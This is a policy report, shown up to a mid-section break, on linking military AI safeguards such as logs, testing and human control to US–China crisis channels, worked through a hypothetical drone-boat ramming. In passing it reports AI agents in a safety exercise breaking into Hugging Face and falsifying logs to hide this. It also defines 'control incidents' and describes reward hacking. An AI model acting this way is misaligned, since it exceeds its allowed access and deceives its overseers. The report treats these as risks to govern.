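# Linking technical safeguards for military AI to political crisis institutions between rival states

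## How technical safeguards and political institutions meet in a military AI crisis

An AI-powered military crisis is a confrontation between states that is caused or worsened by the use or failure of a military system containing artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces already use such systems to sort surveillance data, steer drones and help commanders pick targets. Safeguards against a crisis exist at two levels. The technical level consists of logs, tests, limits on what a system may do, and points where a human must approve. The political level consists of leaders' commitments, agreements, commissions, hotlines and law. When a system fails, leaders decide how to respond, but they need facts that the engineers hold. People, rules and messages link the two levels by carrying facts up to leaders and commitments down to the technical level. This link is meant to keep a rival from mistaking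 an accident for an attack.

### A swarm that leaves its area

In a hypothetical case, a navy sends twelve uncrewed boats to patrol a rectangle of open sea. Their software divides the area among them and lets them block intruders, while one operator on a ship forty nautical miles away can watch and halt them. At 03:10 the satellite positioning signal they steer by begins to drift. Half an hour later they are nine miles outside the rectangle, where they meet a rival's patrol boat and class it as an intruder. Two of them ram its stern. By 03:50 the patrol boat has no steering and two of its sailors have broken bones. The operator could have halted the boats at any moment but did not, because her screen used the same signal and showed all twelve in their assigned positions.

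By 04:30 the engineers on the control ship know from their log that the recorded position jumped, when the software classed the patrol boat as an intruder, and that no human gave an order to ram. They do not know why the signal drifted. The cause could have been solar weather, a faulty receiver, or jamming, possibly by the rival. The log is classified, perhaps twenty people can read its format, and the contractor that wrote the software holds part of it.

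The head of government, woken at 04:35, has no use for the file. She needs to know whether anyone ordered this, whether it is over, whether the navy's other swarms might do the same that morning, and what she can tell the rival that it would have reason to believe. The rival's commanders see twelve boats that crossed a line in formation and crippled a ship, and they have two destroyers an hour's sailing away. An explanation has to reach them within that hour to change much, but getting the log off the ship takes most of the hour.

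The times and numbers are made up, but the ingredients are real. A Harvard study group, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, described uncrewed surface vessels that extend the US Navy's reach into contested waters and networked swarms meant to overwhelm defences. They warned that such weapons open new routes to unintended escalation, and that heavy reliance on AI in decisions leaves less room for timely diplomacy. Worked examples are scarce all the same. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, complained in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

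### The exchange between Brookings and Tsinghua

The idea of linking technical safeguards to political institutions comes from a dialogue between American and Chinese scholars. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run this dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts fourteen rounds. The dialogue is Track 2, meaning that experts talk to each other without government participation. In Track 1, officials talk to officials, as American and Chinese delegations did about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Track 1.5 brings officials and experts together. Track 2 talks bind nobody, but they can do slow groundwork. For instance, the two teams found that they needed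 parallel lists of AI terms, one American and one Chinese, to be sure what the other side meant. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American list.

Four members of the dialogue then wrote a joint piece. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed a model, and Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, responded to it, as did Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian, both of the Tsinghua centre. Tsinghua posted Xiao's reply on 18 November 2025 (Xiao, 2025). Sisson argued that most discussion of military AI is either too technical for decision-makers to use or too abstract to yield a principle. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson therefore reduced the crisis to four phases.

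The initiation phase covers the cause of the crisis. This may be a technical failure: a model error that engineers can identify, one they cannot, or a signal distorted by nature. It may also be a government's disruptive or destructive use of a system, whether deliberate, accidental or unauthorised. The action phase is what the platform then does, and the effect phase is the damage to people, infrastructure, forces or the natural environment. In the response phase, the injured state limits the harm, engages the force it blames, or retaliates. If it responds with its own AI-enabled platforms, those can also fail and cause another crisis.

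Sisson points out that a technical failure and a deliberate use look the same to other states, because both appear as something a platform did. In the swarm case, the rival sees the action and its effect, the ramming and the drifting patrol boat. Only the navy that owns the swarm can investigate the initiation, and even its own engineers cannot yet say whether they are dealing with a distorted signal or with jamming. The urgent task for the link between technical safeguards and crisis institutions is therefore to give the rival a credible account of the initiation before it settles on a response. If the link fails, the danger is the one Xiao and colleagues describe, that governments may increasingly take system failures for hostile intent.

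Sisson also distinguishes governance, which makes crises less likely, from preparedness, which limits their harm once they begin. A link does some of both, though its value in the swarm case lies almost entirely in preparedness. Her model sorts causes and offers several ways to rank them, but it does not cover who learns the cause or when, which is a large gap for anyone who has to act at 04:35.

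In his reply, Sun addressed that gap by asking that the next stage of work turn the model into "multilevel governance mechanisms" that connect technical safeguards with political and institutional arrangements. At the technical level, which he calls the micro level, he wants error logs that sort failures by their nature and impact, regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differed greatly from what its makers expected, and closer attention to the role of the human. At the macro, or political, level, he wants agreed red lines, restraint in the arms race through steps such as advance notice of deployments and joint crisis simulations, and eventually a body of law.

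Sun wants both technical safeguards and political institutions because he thinks each fails without the other. He argues that even the best classification of errors will not keep two states calm if they lack political trust and legal norms, because crises rarely come from a machine failure alone and more often from several parties misreading one another. "Rarely" is his judgement, and he says that data on real AI failures in military settings are too thin to support probabilities. But his argument doesn't depend on how rare such crises are. Even when a machine failure is the sole cause, whether a rammed boat leads to an exchange of fire depends on what the rival believes, and a perfect log does not change that belief while it sits in a safe on the control ship.

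The political level alone does no better, as the terms for human control show. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can watch and stop the system, and a human out of the loop has no part in the action. Sun would require one of the first two for nuclear command and for choosing targets in lethal operations, but would let some surveillance and supply systems run without a human if people can trace their actions afterwards. He adds that in many systems the human described as in or on the loop merely signs off, with little real chance to intervene. The swarm's operator was on the loop, but her oversight was useless because her screen showed false information.

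After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had ruled out starting any major military operation without a person taking part, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Even if one did, the swarm's owner in this case would have complied with it while the patrol boat was still adrift, because nobody launched a major operation that night and a human was involved throughout.

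Kahl's reply explains why technical safeguards are so hard to link to political institutions. He describes a double distinguishability problem, in which military AI software is hard to tell from civilian AI software, and a drone or satellite that runs AI is hard to tell from one that does not. Checking an agreement therefore requires openness that each side may regard as inviting espionage. To get around this, Kahl looks for "no-regrets" steps. Most of those he lists are confidence-building measures, which make a state's conduct more predictable to others without limiting its weapons. The two governments could give notice of drone swarm exercises, exchange the principles and paperwork by which they test AI systems but not the code, and agree in advance how to communicate when an AI-enabled platform does something its owner did not intend.

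The four authors disagree more than their courteous tone suggests about whether trust must come first. Sun holds that technical agreements stay fragile without confidence-building and eventually law. Xiao, reasoning from the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself alarm the other, says rebuilding basic trust is the only viable path. Kahl points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals while each was preparing to destroy the other. If trust must come first, a link between technical safeguards and crisis institutions will be among the last things two rivals build.

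Kahl has the stronger argument about notice of accidents. A government whose boats have just rammed a ship by mistake wants to say so whether or not it trusts the government it is telling. But a government whose boats rammed the ship on purpose would send the same message. The government receiving the message lacks a way to tell the two cases apart, which either goodwill or evidence could provide.

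Sun has since become more cautious about how much can happen at the technical level. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already share on military matters "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". Designers should therefore probably plan a link between safeguards and crisis institutions that needs very little technical exchange to start working.

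### Governance with no authority on top

Sun took "multilevel governance" from political science, where it has a fairly exact meaning. *Multilevel governance* (Hooghe, Marks and Schakel, 2020) defines it as the dispersion of authority within and beyond national states, where authority means the competence to make binding decisions that people regard as legitimate. The standard example is the European Union, where binding decisions are made at European, national, regional and local level.

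*Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (Hooghe and Marks, 2003) describes two main patterns of governance. Type I consists of a few nested levels of general-purpose government that last for decades and usually answer to a single court system. Type II consists of bodies with one task each, such as a water district or a commission for a shared river. These bodies overlap, and they are created and dissolved as demand changes. They generally sit within a Type I order that gives them their legal basis.

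Rival states lack that outer order. No court or council has the authority over both the United States and China to order the release of a log, assign blame for a collision, or punish a false report. Within each state, authority works as usual, so a defence minister can order an admiral to hand over the file. A link between rivals therefore joins two chains of command, neither of which can command the other. They can exchange facts and promises, but each side must have its own reason to send a message and its own means of checking the one it receives. Sun's phrase fits the two chains of command well, but it fits the link between them only by analogy.

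Type II is still the nearest model, since Hooghe and Marks find it wherever states deal with cross-border problems without a common authority. They count more than 150 environmental treaties, most with a single narrow purpose. Such bodies are fragile. Of the 1,063 intergovernmental organisations that existed in 1981, 723 (about two-thirds) survived the next decade, whereas a similar share of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 lasted fifty years. Anyone who sets up a body to run the link should expect it to decline without steady upkeep.

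Their account also gives a reason to start with two states and leave a wider agreement for later. Two states that know they will keep dealing with each other can answer a breach tit for tat, and that prospect keeps both fairly honest. With more parties, cheating is harder to punish and free riding is more rewarding. But tit for tat works only if each side can see a breach when it happens, and in military AI, Kahl's double problem hides many breaches.

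Multilevel governance also lets lower levels of government deal directly with each other across a border. In the Upper Rhine valley, Swiss cantons, a French department and a German region run joint councils and planning boards. A navy's test engineers aren't allowed to contact their counterparts in a rival navy directly, so nearly all communication between the two sides has to go through their leaders.

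The leaders are then in what Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called a two-level game, in which a head of government has to bargain with other governments and within her own country at the same time. These levels are different from Sun's. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany, Japan and the United States traded economic promises and then largely kept them. Putnam's evidence suggests this was possible only because a strong minority inside each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding. Putnam also stresses that any international deal needs ratification at home, formal or informal. A link between rivals will need similar supporters inside each defence establishment, perhaps among the officers responsible for safety at sea. A leader who tells a rival at 04:45 that her navy's boats went out of control will have to defend the admission at home that same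 morning, so her side needs to have agreed beforehand that she may make it.

### The order of the work

Linking technical safeguards to political crisis institutions requires seven tasks, and their order matters. If rival states open a hotline before agreeing on what the logs must contain, nobody will be able to check the apologies sent over it.

1. Cover: decide which failures and uses the link deals with. A ramming belongs on the list, while a drone that strays for a minute and returns may not.
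2. Require: turn a pledge of human control into features that an examiner could check, such as a second, independent source of position for the operator's screen. The proof lies in testing and evaluation records, the documents that show how people tested, evaluated, verified and validated a system before and during its use (TEVV for short).
3. Record and prove: keep logs that survive the accident, and find a way to convince a rival that nobody has doctored them. A cryptographic commitment can help. It is a short code, published now, that later proves a secret record has not changed since.
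4. Alert: get the news from the operator to the national leadership in minutes, in words the leadership can use.
5. Transmit: tell the other government through an incident channel, a standing line for reports of serious incidents. A notification threshold, the agreed level of seriousness at which a state should use the channel, spares both sides an argument at four in the morning about whether to call.
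6. Host: give the link to a host institution, the body or agreement that owns it, staffs it and reviews how it works.
7. Test: run the whole thing in exercises, with false positions and sleeping ministers, and keep it running when relations turn bad.

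## Deciding which failures and uses to cover

Before one government can report an incident to a rival, the two need a shared list of what counts as an incident. An officer who learns that two boats have rammed a patrol vessel has to find that event on the list, and her counterpart has to find it under the same name. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel without such a list. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent said the two governments had settled on an "incident line" but still had to discuss protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are". He suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as candidates.

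### Sorting incidents by cause

The natural place to start is the initiation phase of Sisson's model, with its three types of technical failure and four types of government use. A government disrupts a function when it corrupts, distorts, denies or floods it, and it can destroy one by physical force or through a computer network. For the twelve boats, the seven types might look like this:

| Type of cause | What it could mean for the swarm |
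|---|---|
| Identifiable error in the AI model | Engineers trace the ramming to a fault in the software that classes ships |
| Unidentifiable error in the AI model | The software passes every test, and nobody can explain why it chose to ram |
| Unintentional signal distortion | Solar weather shifts the satellite positions |
| Intentional disruption | The navy orders the boats to jam the patrol boat's radio |
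| Intentional destruction | The navy orders the boats to ram |
| Accidental or unauthorised disruption | The boats jam the radio by mistake, or a captain has them do it without orders |
| Accidental or unauthorised destruction | An operator mistypes the patrol area, or a captain orders the ramming on his own authority |

Some of the boundaries between types are awkward. Sisson puts accidental and unauthorised use in the same type, though a rival will react to them differently. A typing error is over once someone corrects it, while the captain may still command other boats. Jamming by the rival doesn't fit clearly into any type either. If the rival drowned out the satellite signal with an ordinary transmitter, the distortion was neither natural nor caused with an AI-enabled platform.

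Sun, in his reply to Sisson, wants a sharper distinction between errors that engineers can comprehend and those they cannot. Comprehensible errors include flawed algorithms, poor data and sensors that disconnect. Incomprehensible errors come from opaque models or from systems that keep learning in ways nobody controls. Sun would track these through the cases they produce, such as a drone that misidentifies a target or a missile defence system that fails to recognise an incoming threat. The distinction matters to a rival because it determines what the system's owner can honestly promise. After a comprehensible error, a navy can say that it has found and repaired the fault, but after an incomprehensible one it can only say that it has switched the boats off. Engineers may come to understand an error only after a month in the laboratory, so the list should let a government reclassify an incident.

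Puscas's *AI and International Security*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2023, covers a wider range of risks and divides them into two groups. Risks of the technology comprise unintended safety failures, deliberate cyberattacks on how a system learns or acts, and problems in how people and machines interact, such as an operator trusting a system too much. Risks to global security comprise miscalculation, escalation and proliferation.

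Puscas covers the engineering in much more detail than Sisson. Her safety failures include reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing its job. For example, a model rewarded for each military truck it detects may circle a small area and count the same truck repeatedly. They also include distributional shift, in which a system fails because conditions differ from those of its training. Engineers need these terms for their own records, but they are of little use to a rival whose patrol boat has been disabled. Her category of problems between people and machines is more useful to negotiators. A system can work as designed and still cause an accident because its operator misjudged what it could do, and none of Sisson's three technical failures covers that case.

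The global security cluster is less useful because an officer can't report escalation or proliferation as an event. Escalation is a possible result of an incident, and proliferation takes years. Puscas also didn't rank the risks, since she meant her map as a basis for later talks between states. Negotiators need to draft their own list, and can then use her map to check it for gaps.

Kahl calls for the two governments to write a bilateral taxonomy of failure modes and incidents, categorised by risk, volume and time, and to agree on definitions of the four government uses. They could begin with parallel glossaries like those Brookings describes. Each side would write down what it means by "accidental disruption", for example, and the two would compare texts before trying to merge them. The definitions should cover deliberate attacks, even though no government is likely to confess to one on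 this channel, because a report of an accident is also a denial of an attack, and the government that receives it should know exactly what the sender is denying.

### Entries that an officer can use at night

Sorting the list only by cause is impractical because the cause is usually the last thing anyone learns. At 04:30 the engineers on the control ship could not rule out solar weather, a faulty receiver or jamming, which belong in different places on the list. If the duty to report depended on the cause, the navy could wait for its investigation to finish, and the rival's destroyers would arrive before the report. Negotiators should therefore define the entries by the action and its effect, which both sides can observe, and record the cause in a separate field that allows "unknown".

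Puscas describes an incident that such an entry would catch. A surveillance drone flies near a contested border during high tension. Its makers have trained its navigation software on real footage and simulated trips so that it can cope with jammed or faked satellite signals. The computer vision fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, the drone crosses the border, and the neighbour may respond with force at once. An entry that reads "an uncrewed military aircraft enters another state's airspace without orders" covers this flight whether the cause is the software, the weather or a jammer. The neighbour can also confirm the crossing on its own radar, without relying on the owner's word. Sun names land borders and contested waters as focal cases for work on scenarios, and they would suit a first draft of the list because the other state can confirm incidents there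 itself.

### Three ways to rank, and what they do to three systems

Negotiators will not settle every entry in one meeting, so they need to decide which to take up first. Sisson thinks governance measures will last only if both sides accept a method for deciding what to govern, and she offers three. States can rank by risk (the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness), by volume (the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis), or by maturity (how soon a system will be ready for military use).

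The table applies all three to a classifier that labels objects in surveillance images, a drone swarm, and an early-warning system for incoming missiles. All the numbers are invented. Probability is the chance that the system starts a crisis in a year of service, and seriousness is a score on an arbitrary scale.

| System | Probability | Seriousness | Risk | Scenarios | Time until service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
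| Surveillance classifier | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 12 | In service |
| Drone swarm | 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 | 20 | One year |
| Early-warning system | 0.01 | 50 | 0.50 | 5 | Four years |

Early warning ranks first by risk, the swarm ranks first by volume, and the classifier ranks first by maturity. A delegation could therefore put any of the three at the top by choosing the ranking method, without having to argue about the system itself.

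The ranking by risk is also fragile. Halving the probability for early warning to 0.005 cuts its risk to 0.25 and drops it from first place to last. It ranks first whenever the probability is above 0.008 and last whenever it is below 0.006, so a change of about 0.002 can be enough to move it from one end to the other. Experience could hardly settle such a small difference, and both delegations could reasonably keep their opinions after a century without a crisis. If each year is independent of the last, a system with a yearly probability of 0.01 has a 37 per cent chance of running for a hundred years without starting a crisis, and one with a yearly probability of 0.005 has a 61 per cent chance.

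Sisson accepts that there is no widely agreed way to estimate these probabilities. Sun calls them incalculable for now and says that current risk ratings rest largely on experts' subjective judgement. The seriousness score is just as uncertain. If one delegation gave a false missile warning 500 points because it could end in nuclear war, early warning would still rank far ahead, even at the lower probability.

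Counting scenarios avoids the need to estimate probabilities, but Sisson and Sun both point out that nobody can foresee every scenario, so the counts are incomplete by an unknown amount. The counts also depend on how finely the counter divides scenarios. A ramming in fog and a ramming at night could count as one scenario or two, and a delegation that wants the rival's swarms ranked first can raise their count by splitting scenarios further. The method also ignores severity, so it ranks twenty ways to damage a patrol boat above five ways to set off a nuclear alert.

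Sun thinks maturity is perhaps the most workable measure, because it ties rules to the systems closest to use, but he worries that it neglects immature technologies that may suddenly enter service. Sisson notes that it relies on predictions about product development, which states would have to keep updating. Each government also keeps its own schedule secret, so each would have to rank the other's systems partly by guesswork.

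Sun proposes a hybrid, in which states deal first with mature applications and keep a watch on emerging ones. In the example, negotiators would write entries for the classifier now and for the swarm before it arrives next year, and put early warning on a watch list. This is a sensible order of work, but early warning, which could do the most damage, would get the least attention until it is nearly in service, and agreeing an entry may take longer than the watch list allows. A crude override would fix this by putting anything that touches nuclear command or missile warning on the main list at once, whatever its rank. Sisson leaves room for such a rule, since she would let states rank by the severity of the effects on civilians or combine several criteria. She sees no basis for trusting one method over another, but she does not accept that uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

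### Agreeing with a rival who hides its priorities

Any ranking assumes that delegations will say what worries them most, and they have good reasons not to. A government that puts its own early-warning software first suggests to its rival that the software is unreliable, or that its development is further along than the rival thought. An honest date for a system's entry into service gives the rival useful intelligence. Puscas describes attackers who probe a model with different inputs to learn how to manipulate it later, and a navy's list of the failures it fears would help them. Delegations also bargain by feigning alarm about the systems where their rival leads and calm about those where they lead themselves.

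Governments can also honestly disagree about which risks matter most. Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, summarises consultations that UNIDIR facilitated for five regions in 2025. The risks participants raised fell into nine groups, and many were common to all regions. But African states put much of their emphasis on the spread of AI to armed groups, while a number of states in West Asia and the Middle East were deeply concerned about AI and nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could differ in the same way even if both were candid, and neither could easily tell whether the other's stated concerns were sincere.

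Fortunately, a list doesn't require a shared ranking or shared probabilities. Each entry is a conditional promise: if this happens, we will tell you. Let p be the probability that the event happens in a given year, b the harm that a prompt message would avert, and c what the message costs in embarrassment and lost secrets. Let F be the yearly cost of keeping the entry on the list and training people to use it. The entry is worth having when

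p × (b − c) > F

If F is small, the answer depends mostly on whether b is greater than c. Suppose one government thinks a swarm will ram someone once in ten years, and the other thinks once in a thousand. With an invented net benefit (b − c) of 100 and an upkeep (F) of 0.05, the expected net benefit is 10 for the first government and 0.1 for the second. Both figures exceed the upkeep, so both governments should sign. The second will think its promise requires little of it. Probabilities matter more when F is large, for instance when an entry requires new sensors or a desk staffed around the clock, so a first list should avoid such entries.

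Some systems are so secret that c exceeds b for their owner, who will not agree to list them however the entry is worded. Xiao advises both governments to mark out the sensitive areas where cooperation is not feasible and then to resist enlarging them, which at least keeps the gaps visible. Every entry on the list should bind both sides, so that a delegation that pads it with entries aimed at the rival's drones has to report on its own drones in the same terms. The two sides can also exchange drafts simultaneously and begin with the entries that appear in both. Both measures reduce what a side can gain by lying, though neither exposes a lie.

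### Lists that fail in use

An entry such as "any malfunction of a military system containing AI" would be easy to agree on but too broad to stay useful. Participants in the consultations that Afina attended asked whether the military domain includes AI-powered office software and cloud services that armed forces use as civilians do. She gave the term the widest possible scope, which suits a survey of opinion. On a channel between rivals, that scope would cause a report of the ramming to get lost among reports of office software errors, such as misfiled leave requests, and the officers receiving them would learn to let messages wait.

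Definitions of weapons can be too wide or too narrow. The United States defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Critics object that this could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*). Another influential definition requires a system to expand its capabilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention, which excludes most systems in service.

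Vague wording is harder to notice because it sounds reasonable in a speech. Washington proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). By November Bessent was describing a direct channel for "serious incidents", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Leaders can't be expected to define terms in a speech, but the duty officer needs a definition. A government is likely to say that a drone straying for a minute affects national security if the drone is its rival's, but not if it is its own. Concrete entries leave less room for this bias, and an agreed notification threshold leaves even less.

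Officers who draft a list alone will probably think of ships, aircraft and missiles, and forget software that moves through networks by itself. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. This was a company's accident and the target was civilian, but if the agents had entered a Chinese naval network, Beijing would have had little way to tell the accident from an American operation.

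Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger for a notification is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. Triolo's test is better for military crises, because an agent that copies files from a naval network does no damage but still looks like preparation for war. Taken literally, though, his test would include any bot that accessed a website without permission, so the entry should name the networks it covers.

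American agencies have already written some usable wording. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined a "control incident", according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. It means significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, when neither an operator nor an adversary directed them. The definition comes from voluntary guidance, mainly for training and evaluating agents, but it fits what a government would most want to say after such an intrusion, which is that nobody ordered it.

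Even a good entry on agents needs someone to supply the facts. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate column, that the leading AI companies in the United States and China do not currently provide the information a channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires these companies to report safety incidents to the government. The Chinese government has broad authority over its technology companies, but several agencies share supervision of them. A navy can order its own engineers to report a failure, but a government may first hear about a company's runaway agent from the rival state.

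Tools that advise commanders are the easiest to leave off the list, because a rival never sees them act. Simmons-Edler and colleagues identify several that are already deployed, including the Pentagon's Project Maven. They propose closer oversight for systems that meet two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning that carries risks such as misidentified targets or drift after deployment, and it must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight. This test covers the advisory tools that many definitions of autonomous weapons miss. It would not cover an unarmed surveillance drone that strays over a border, so it can define only part of the list.

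Puscas warns that such tools can mislead commanders about the battlefield, that people under stress may trust them more than usual, and that the tools can have consequences as grave as those of autonomous weapons because they shape decisions to use force. Suppose a forecasting tool wrongly predicts that the rival's fleet is about to attack, and an admiral sends out his destroyers. A human gave every order, so the admiral has kept any pledge of human control, and the rival sees only a deliberate deployment. A usable entry would cover any case in which a state moves its forces or raises their alert level because of an AI output it later finds to be false. Governments will resist this entry because a report under it would reveal how far their commanders rely on the tool, so it will probably be among the last that either side accepts.

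## Turning a pledge of human control into requirements that can be checked

American and Chinese presidents discussed human control of weapons at summits in Lima in November 2024 and Shenzhen in November 2026. Neither meeting produced anything that an engineer could build to or an inspector could examine. Before a president's statement can change what an uncrewed boat does, someone has to turn it into an order for commanders, someone else has to turn the order into a software feature, and a tester has to find out whether the feature works when a tired operator is using it. Each of them will have to settle questions that the president left open.

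### The sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same words in English in its main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and in one its spokesperson released a few hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

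The matching words are very useful because either government can quote them to the other without arguing about translation. A companion sentence on developing military AI prudently and responsibly is less useful in this way because it appears in the American readout and the spokesperson's overview, but not in Beijing's main account.

The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, not what leads up to it. Suppose warning software wrongly reports forty incoming missiles, and a president who has six minutes to respond orders a launch. The president has kept the pledge, because a human controlled the decision. The sentence also doesn't specify which human must decide, so it doesn't exclude a junior officer with delegated authority. And "affirmed the need" is not a promise to do anything by a certain date.

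Sun also notes that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and he considers it often technically infeasible to tell the two apart. A government could therefore guard the nuclear launch order and still let software move the same missiles around for conventional missions, and a rival watching by satellite would not know which mission it was seeing. Sun would work on ways to judge in real time what an activation means, rather than try to separate the systems.

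### Three versions of the understanding from Shenzhen

The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Donald Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November 2026. Their agreement on military AI is known from an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times quoted three ways he described it: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

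These are three different pledges. The first covers every military decision, but it assumes that the AI makes the decision and a human is only involved, and an officer who loads the map would count as involved. The second forbids autonomy only in major actions, and Bessent did not say how large an action must be to count as major. The third applies only to the launch, so a human could start an operation and leave the rest to software.

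Beijing's account is very different from all of them. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes no agreement on military AI. Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Control is a stronger word than involvement, and "always" allows no exception for minor actions. But Xi did not mention military use, and Xinhua presents the remark as his own view, whereas it states explicitly that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The Chinese account therefore sets a stricter standard for the human role than the American one but, unlike the American one, does not cover weapons.

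Trump and Xi could have put something in writing, since they issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin the same day. Ozimek (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that the three governments published similar versions, which differed mainly in the order of the names. None of the four points in that report concerns AI. The declaration repeats the line that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which Ronald Reagan used in 1984 and the United States and the Soviet Union adopted jointly in 1985. Such wording can evidently outlast the leaders who first agreed on it, but it doesn't compel anyone. Putin remarked that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

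Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work. The action plan would be an obvious place to put this in writing. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The table applies the Lima sentence and the widest and narrowest of Bessent's versions to four invented events.

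| Event | Lima, 2024 (nuclear use) | Bessent: no major operation launched without a human | Bessent: humans involved in any military decision AI makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats ram a patrol boat while their operator watches a false screen | Not covered | Kept, since nobody launched a major operation | Arguable, since she was watching |
| An admiral sends out destroyers because a forecasting tool wrongly predicts an attack | Not covered | Kept, since he gave the order | Kept, since he made the decision |
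| An officer approves an air campaign, and software then picks 300 targets | Not covered | Kept, since an officer launched it | Depends on whether each target is a decision |
| A president orders a nuclear launch after a false warning from AI | Kept | Kept | Kept |

None of the three wordings clearly forbids any of the four events. In the admiral's and the president's cases, the machine only gave advice, which a pledge about who decides does not cover. Negotiators could try to extend the pledge to advice, but staff officers will soon use AI for most of their work, and a rule requiring special approval for every piece of machine advice would quickly become unworkable. It would be more practical to require staff to log any AI advice that contributes to an order to move forces or use weapons, and to show the commander at least one source that does not depend on the AI tool. This would not have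 stopped the admiral, but it might have made him hesitate, and his government could have used the log afterwards to learn why he sailed.

### What silence means

Kahl has proposed a pledge that is much easier to turn into checkable requirements. It would require "affirmative human authorization" for any use of a weapon, including by a platform that runs on AI, in peacetime and in routine encounters between American and Chinese forces, such as air intercepts and ships shadowing one another. The pledge covers every use of a weapon in these settings, so nobody has to decide whether a particular use is major. Because authorization must be affirmative, a weapon may not be used if the human does nothing.

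The two main kinds of human control differ in what the system does when the operator doesn't respond. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval, while with a human on the loop, it carries on until someone stops it. The difference hardly matters while the operator is alert and the radio works. When the radio fails, an uncrewed boat with a human in the loop drifts, but one with a human on the loop continues what it was doing.

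Sun would accept either type for nuclear command, including a system that proceeds towards a launch unless someone halts it. That is too loose, because such a system has made the decision itself, which is hard to reconcile with the sentence from Lima. Kahl's wording rules out such systems for routine encounters, and negotiators could use the same wording for nuclear weapons.

His sorting by function also has a weakness in areas such as some surveillance work, where he would eventually do without a human in the loop. A drone that photographs fishing ports has a harmless function, but it can stray over a border as easily as an armed one. The type of loop should therefore depend on what a platform could do by accident. A drone within a few miles of a border would need closer supervision than the same drone over its own training range.

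Even affirmative authorisation might not have saved the patrol boat. Suppose the swarm had sent its operator a request to ram an intruder in its patrol area. Her screen showed all twelve boats inside the rectangle, so the request would have looked plausible. She could have been diligent and still approved it, because she had no way to find out that it was wrong. Sun's complaint that human control is often a formality can therefore apply to diligent operators as well as to bored officers who approve everything.

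### One pledge, followed down to the log

Kahl's pledge on routine encounters can serve as the worked example, and the twelve boats as the system it must cover. All the numbers are invented.

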